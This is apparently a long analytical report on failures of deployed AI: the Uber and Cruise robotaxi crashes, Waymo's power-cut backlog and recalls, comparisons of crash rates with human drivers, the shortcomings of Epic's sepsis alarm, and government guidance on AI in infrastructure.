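|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
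| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software treated the situation as an emergency for the first time.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it did not assign that goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movements, but only while the pedestrian's classification stayed the same.

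### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

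If the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits after the delay, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard just to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in time if it had made a correct prediction. Under Uber's limits, full braking took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up. From 44.6 mph, or about 20 metres per second, the car would travel 26 metres during the build-up and another 16 before stopping, for a total of 42 metres. It therefore had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the crash, and by then the sensors had been detecting the woman for more than three seconds.

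With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away. Braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to 30 to 35 mph, so the wrong predictions and the slow build-up of braking did more harm than the delay alone. Uber later raised the limit on that build-up to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to just over 20 mph.

### The person at the wheel

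The operator was the car's fallback, and was supposed to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

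The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a later test at the site, a police officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. Seeing the colleague was easier than spotting the woman before the crash, but the test suggests that she could have been seen.

Long distraction is typical of what the NTSB calls automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine closely because it usually works. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Dietterich and Horvitz had warned in 2015 about handing control to a person who has not been paying attention. In Tempe, the software made taking control even harder by giving almost no warning.

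Until autumn 2017, Uber put a second employee in each car to record unusual events. It then gave that task to the operator as well, which allowed it to run more cars. If two people each look away 34% of the time, independently, both are looking away about 12% of the time (0.34²). The true figure could be higher, because two people in a car can distract each other, or lower, because a colleague could have told the operator to put the phone away.

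### Four kinds of cause

The table groups the main causes by where they arose. The grouping is approximate because the NTSB describes what the software did, but not which parts Uber's engineers trained and which they wrote by hand. Classification is normally a learned part of a self-driving system.

| Kind of cause | What went wrong | What Uber changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception | The class kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | New software, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact in Uber's simulation |
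| Hand-written rules | The software dropped tracking histories, did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and delayed braking | It keeps the histories, allows for such crossings and brakes at once, even if only to soften a crash |
| Human supervision | The operator looked down for five of the last six seconds | Two operators in each car, with real-time monitoring of their attention |
| Company decisions | Uber removed the second operator, rarely checked the others and had no dedicated safety manager | Plans for a formal safety management system |

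Uber's software had no rule for jaywalkers, though the danger was known. The company trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated people crossing the road, and operators said they routinely met jaywalkers during tests.

Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said the radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo solved both problems before testing resumed that December.

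Managers could review video from a camera inside the car but seldom did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

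### Does a list of technical problems miss how accidents happen?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2024) argue that accidents like this one do not fit the technical categories of the 2016 agenda. They took three of the five problems listed by Amodei and colleagues and compared each with real cases. They wrote the workshop paper at New York University's AI Now Institute, and its newest references date from 2020.

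Raji and Dobbe treat Tempe as a failure of safe exploration in which a company, rather than an algorithm, was exploring. Uber was collecting data on public roads with a product that everyone expected to fail at times, so other road users bore the risk while Uber learned. Amodei and colleagues had defined an accident as harm that the designer did not expect. Raji and Dobbe reply that the failures were expected, and that one of them led to a death because safety measures were missing.

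Their second case is the fatal crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Tesla's Autopilot did not detect a truck across the road, and the driver did nothing. Safety researchers had been studying how to make sure that a person can interrupt a machine. The Tesla driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time, but the car had no effective way of keeping the driver ready to do so.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should study engineering practice as well as theory, start from real cases, and give people affected by a system a say in its safety requirements. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) later made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries.

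Their account of Tempe wrongly presents the inadequate safety culture as the official cause. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the culture as the source of contributing causes. Technical changes would also probably have saved the woman's life, as Volvo's and Uber's simulations suggest. But these changes were mostly ordinary programming, such as keeping a list of an object's earlier positions, and didn't require solving any of the five research problems. Someone at Uber had to look for the gaps and have the authority to stop testing until engineers had fixed them.

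Dietterich had accepted much of this in a short 2018 paper, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He argued that where mistakes could be catastrophic, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. Such organisations, which include the crews of aircraft carriers, do dangerous work with very few accidents. They treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, closely watch daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises and let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank.

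By this standard, the 18 phone violations were a warning about the operator's job as well as about the 18 employees. Dietterich includes the organisation in AI safety but keeps the technical problems, since operators can learn more easily from near misses if the car reports them. It is less clear how a company rushing to launch a new product and changing its software every few weeks can acquire habits that carrier crews developed over decades.

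### Cruise: a safety manoeuvre that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb with her trapped underneath. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

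The software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact. After a minor side collision, pulling over makes sense because it clears the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", the safe state a driverless car should end up in after a fault. To get there, the car had to move, relying on the same perception software that had just lost track of the woman.

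Accounts differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Cruise called the impact unavoidable, and the engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise had commissioned, concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have avoided it in several ways, but that its programming did not recognise that the other car was about to hit a pedestrian in the next lane. There is less dispute about the dragging, which could not have happened if the car had waited for a person's permission before moving again.

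Cruise also failed as an organisation. Its remote assistance staff apparently knew almost immediately that the car had dragged the woman, but its crisis team worked this out only early the next morning. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. A law firm that investigated for the company blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

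### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has cars that wait for a person's confirmation in some situations. On 20 December 2025, this precaution helped turn a power failure in San Francisco into a transport failure. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went out across the city.

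Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights on the day of the power cut. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited.

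Such a backlog can form suddenly. If ten remote workers each need half a minute per request, together they can answer 20 a minute. Few cars wait long when 15 requests arrive each minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer. Cars that stop in traffic may also hold up others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, a problem that is hard to solve if the system treats each car separately.

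Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of the stops were related to traffic lights, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. It had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because the power cut had also hit some of its own facilities.

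*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo car was in its way. Two other Waymo cars obstructed firefighters, one of them at the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785.

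The hotline had already been slow during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The city concedes that it cannot tell from its records which effects came from the stopped cars and which from the power cut. It wants the state to require each company to have an emergency plan that scales with the size of its fleet.

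Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. But at a hearing in March 2026 it declined to say how many cars it has per remote worker, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Without that ratio, outsiders cannot calculate how large a power cut the new arrangements could handle.

### Recalls and investigations in 2026

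A recall of self-driving software is usually an update that the company sends to every car. Waymo announced its first recall over school buses in December 2025. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses, one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car.

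In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said every car had the update. The company says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NTSB began a separate inquiry into the same behaviour earlier in the year.

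Several other recalls concerned unusual road conditions:

- In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. An empty car had driven into floodwater on 20 April, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.
- In June it recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways, which had happened at least 13 times (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*).
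- In November it issued two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. California had just barred its cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

In these situations, a car has to treat the road differently than usual. A lane that is flooded or blocked by traffic cones, for example, still appears on the map as a lane. Fixing each fault after it first occurs works tolerably well if the first occurrence is harmless, as most of these were. But the school-bus case shows that a company can also mistakenly believe it has fixed a fault.

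NHTSA and NTSB are also investigating a collision in January, when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle and its car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. Since a car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, braking by that much would have removed at least seven-eighths of the energy. The company also says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

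### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers in the places where they operate. The most independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years.

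The estimate is based on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76% if the human rate is accurate. Results for single cities are less certain. IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% above human drivers' rate. Collision Repair Mag notes that the Austin figure covers only about 555,000 miles, in which average human drivers would have had about two crashes.

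Waymo's own more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They exclude freeways, and Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
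| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human injury rate is adjusted upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%. The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be as low as about 85%.

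Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on Waymo's descriptions of its crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. It had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively, than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

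#### Empty cars and missing mileage

Few other companies publish how far their cars drive, so outsiders cannot calculate similar rates for them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead compared the types of crash, using the reports that all US operators must file with NHTSA. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The analysis cannot show whether driverless cars or human drivers crash more often.

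Jang also found that 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. An empty car has no passengers to injure, so its crashes look milder. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with people in them are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars may also explain some of the reduction in injuries per mile, which would be a real reduction in harm but not evidence of better driving.

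The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and the wording can mislead. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of these that way from the text. IIHS relied on people to read such descriptions, and its paper *Rise of the machines* warns that this method cannot keep up as the fleets grow.

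#### What the mileage can say about deaths

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. The United States had about 1.34 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. With one death, it would need a total of about 354 million miles, which is more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. The national figure also includes country roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

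Rates per mile also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus. An average over past miles is also a poor guide to conditions that affect the whole fleet at once. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but Waymo's cars share much of their software, and regulators estimated that the flooding defect was present in all 3,791 recalled cars.

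## Hospitals: a sepsis alarm that missed most cases

The Epic Sepsis Model is an alarm used in hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021, about three years after the model's release, a study at the University of Michigan's hospital showed that it had missed two thirds of patients with sepsis. Such failures are harder to notice than a robotaxi crash, which leaves a damaged car and a report to regulators. When the software misses a sick patient, staff see no alert, just as they would for a healthy patient.

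Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in deaths (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). But the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder illnesses.

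Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company trained its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model came with the record system, so a hospital could adopt it without buying from another supplier.

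The original model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. The model ranks patients and prompts someone to check on them, but it cannot order treatment.

### What the Michigan study found

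In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what later happened to patients in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted an alert whenever a score reached 6. The table is calculated from their published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
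|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 843 of the 6,971 alerts, about 12%, were for patients with sepsis. Picking patients at random would have been right 6.6% of the time. The absence of an alert also did little to rule out sepsis, since 5.4% of the patients without one developed it.

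Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the model caught. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received them in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

Researchers usually summarise a model like this with a discrimination score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

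### An alarm that followed the doctors

Part of the model's apparent accuracy came from the judgment of the doctors it was supposed to warn, because its inputs included antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score could rise and trigger an alert for a condition the doctor already suspected.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. It treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the formal definition. The study then calculated the model's performance three times, leaving out more of the late predictions each time.

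| Predictions included | Discrimination score | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff first acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 4.9% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so before staff acted, an alert was no better than choosing a patient at random. The orders are an imperfect sign that staff suspected sepsis, because they sometimes request the same tests for other reasons. The model also had less information early in a stay. Even so, a hospital that looked only at the 0.87 would have believed it had an excellent early warning system.

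Some of Con Edison's models had a similar flaw, but their perfect predictions were a warning sign, whereas a score of 0.87 looks like an ordinary good result.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 study used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

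The objection about the threshold is weak. Michigan used a threshold of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Epic recommended 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The discrimination score of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold, because it is based only on comparisons between pairs of patients.

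Epic also complained that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. But the original model had fixed weights, so hospitals were limited in what they could tune.

The disagreement over definitions is more serious, because no single test establishes that a patient has sepsis. The Michigan team accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under Epic's own definition, which identified cases by billing codes. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point during the stay, but not when it began, so it is a poor way to judge an early warning.

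Epic also pointed to a study of about 11,500 patients in which deaths fell after a hospital turned on the alerts. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of other changes in care.

### The spring of 2020

The model's behaviour changed within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases, in the same spring that electricity demand forecasts went wrong. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including at most one alert per patient per day.

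| | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients. This can explain only part of the rise in the share of patients who set off alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen only to 953 / 6,634, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or ill in a different way.

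Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and in April 2020 the hospital switched them off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the false alerts to distribution shift. The model had learned to associate fever with bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had fevers caused by Covid-19. One of these researchers chaired the committee that decided to switch the alerts off. The count at 24 hospitals did not include whether alerts were correct, so it cannot show how many of the additional ones were false.

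The hospital could safely switch the model off because doctors and nurses had never stopped watching their patients. Michigan later went back to using the model's alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Hospitals had this problem before they used machine learning. In Aquino's article for the pathology magazine CAP Today, a doctor in St. Louis recalls that an older alert based on simple rules went off for "pretty much everybody" who came to the hospital.

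Better models reduce the problem but do not remove it, because sepsis is rare among the patients they monitor. If a share p of patients has sepsis, and an alarm catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of alerts that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose an alarm catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis. Among patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, perhaps 30% have it, and 77% of the alerts are correct. In a whole hospital, where perhaps 3% of patients have it, only 20% of the alerts are correct.

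Alert fatigue also causes staff to overlook correct alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If staff acknowledge true and false alerts at that same rate, an alarm that catches a third of cases would bring about 4% of cases to their attention.

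### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic released the new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own records. It also uses an international definition of sepsis based on signs of infection and organ damage.

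*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It compared both versions on the same patients, across 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The new version's discrimination score ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90 counting only predictions made before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it does much more than repeat what doctors think.

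Most of its alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

The 60% also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, which the model needs to give a reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught from 60% to about 42%, though staff may well have recognised many of them without the model.

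Dutta and colleagues ran the new version in the background at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing anyone the scores. They judged the same predictions by three official definitions of sepsis. Among 198,494 encounters, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition, and the discrimination score ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Results for different sepsis models can therefore differ partly because the studies defined sepsis differently.

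A high score can also reflect easy cases. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and a model can easily rank most of them below a patient with sepsis. Under the definition of sepsis used to train it, the model scored 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, where telling patients apart is harder and matters more.

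By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### TREWS and the patients whose alerts staff confirmed

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, has a better record. Its developers consulted nurses and doctors on the design. At the hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the system raised an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ damage. Across five hospitals and 469,419 encounters, it flagged 82% of sepsis cases with 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Staff entered a judgement on 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

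These figures are not directly comparable with Epic's. The 38% is based on judgements by staff who had just seen the alert, whereas the Michigan study applied a fixed definition afterwards.

In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues published a prospective study of patients treated after TREWS went into use. Among sepsis patients the system had flagged, those whose alerts a clinician confirmed promptly were less likely to die than those whose alerts were not. The October 2026 commentary describes this as a trial that showed reduced mortality, which overstates the result, because the study did not randomly assign patients to a prompt or late response or compare them with similar patients without the alarm.

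How promptly staff respond may depend on the patient. Suppose half the patients have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Staff promptly confirm 80% of the typical cases and 40% of the confusing ones. The death rate is then 13.3% in the prompt group and 17.5% in the other, even if a prompt response helps nobody. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but they could adjust only for differences in the records.

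Other evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies of many kinds of alert and finds a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used one (plausible range 9% to 29%).

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis alarm from Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS. According to Innolitics (2026), clinicians may use it only alongside other evidence, and it is not validated for children, women in labour or some surgical and trauma patients. Bayesian Health (2026) says the agency had not previously overseen continuous sepsis monitors.

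### Finding failures after deployment

In 2020, nurses noticed within weeks that the Epic model was producing too many alerts, because each one interrupted them. The model also gave no alert for two thirds of sepsis patients, but nobody on a ward could notice this, since it required linking thousands of scores to later diagnoses. Epic's own tests had not revealed the problem, and it became public only because outside researchers did that analysis.

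Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month. If an alarm catches a third of them, one month's records are enough to estimate that share to within about six percentage points, and so to show that the alarm misses most cases. This is much easier than testing life-critical equipment that must fail less than once in a billion hours. But hospitals commonly adopt tools like this alarm without checking them on their own patients, as Wong and colleagues point out in the 2026 study.

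Finlayson and colleagues recommend that each hospital have a committee that tracks the model's accuracy and gives staff an easy way to report odd behaviour. The committee should also watch for changes that seem unrelated to the model. A routine software update can alter the definition of a variable, a merger can bring in different patients, and a new payment rule can change how often doctors record a diagnosis.

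Mass General Brigham first ran a model in the background. This approach works better for an alarm than for a controller, because researchers can compare a hidden sepsis score with what happened to the patient.

The accuracy of the alerts is harder to measure once staff see them. The definition used in the 2026 study counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone orders both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help the patient meet the definition, which makes the alert count as correct. The definition also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treats. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests that the distortion was small. They would have preferred to run both versions in the background, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

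## Rules for AI in infrastructure

Hospitals often adopt sepsis alarms without testing them on their own patients. Governments have begun to write rules for how infrastructure operators should choose, test and supervise such software, but many of these rules are voluntary or not yet in force. In December 2025, US and allied cybersecurity agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding, but its duties for infrastructure now start only in December 2027. Aircraft and robotaxis mostly have their own regulators.

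A hypothetical water company in the Netherlands can illustrate how the guidance and EU law would work in practice. EU law applies there, and the Dutch cybersecurity agency helped write the guidance. Suppose the company buys a learned controller that sets its pumps and valves every five minutes. The controller's objective function is the electricity bill plus penalties for low water pressure. It was trained on three years of the company's records, and the supplier runs it in the cloud.

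### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They set out four principles:

- Understand AI: learn its particular risks, and train staff to check its outputs and to work without it.
- Consider whether it suits the plant: compare it with established tools, protect the plant's data and question suppliers.
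- Establish governance: decide who is responsible for what, and test the system before and during use.
- Build in oversight and failsafes: monitor the system, keep people involved and plan for its failure.

The firmest advice from CISA and its partners is that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Language models can produce plausible but false information, and it is hard to audit how they reached an answer. Their developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The agencies expect smaller predictive models to be used close to the equipment, for example to spot anomalies, and language models to be used mainly in business offices.

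That division is sensible, but predictive models need care too. The sepsis alarm and the demand forecasts that went wrong in 2020 came from predictive models, not language models.

The agencies advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills needed for manual control.

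The guidance includes a fictional example in which a company wants AI to warn of generator failures 30 days in advance. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, and staff would get no warning of it. Elsewhere the agencies tell operators to find out how often a system misses real problems, so the omission is a flaw only in the example.

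### Applying the guidance to the water company

The company could work through the agencies' advice as follows:

1. It compares the controller with a simpler rule, such as filling the water tower at night when electricity is cheap. If the rule achieves most of the savings, the company may not need AI.
2. It negotiates a contract that requires the supplier to explain the AI's functions and to report any sign that the AI can act wrongly. The contract also lets the company switch the AI off.
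3. It decides how the controller connects to the plant. The agencies prefer plants to send data out without giving outside software a permanent way in. That suits a forecaster, but a controller in the cloud has to send commands back. The company could run the controller on its own premises instead.
4. It tests the controller on separate equipment, then with real control hardware, and only then on the live network.
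5. It decides which actions need a person's approval.
6. It sets thresholds for returning to the old controller, adds the AI's possible failures to its emergency plans and trains staff to take over.

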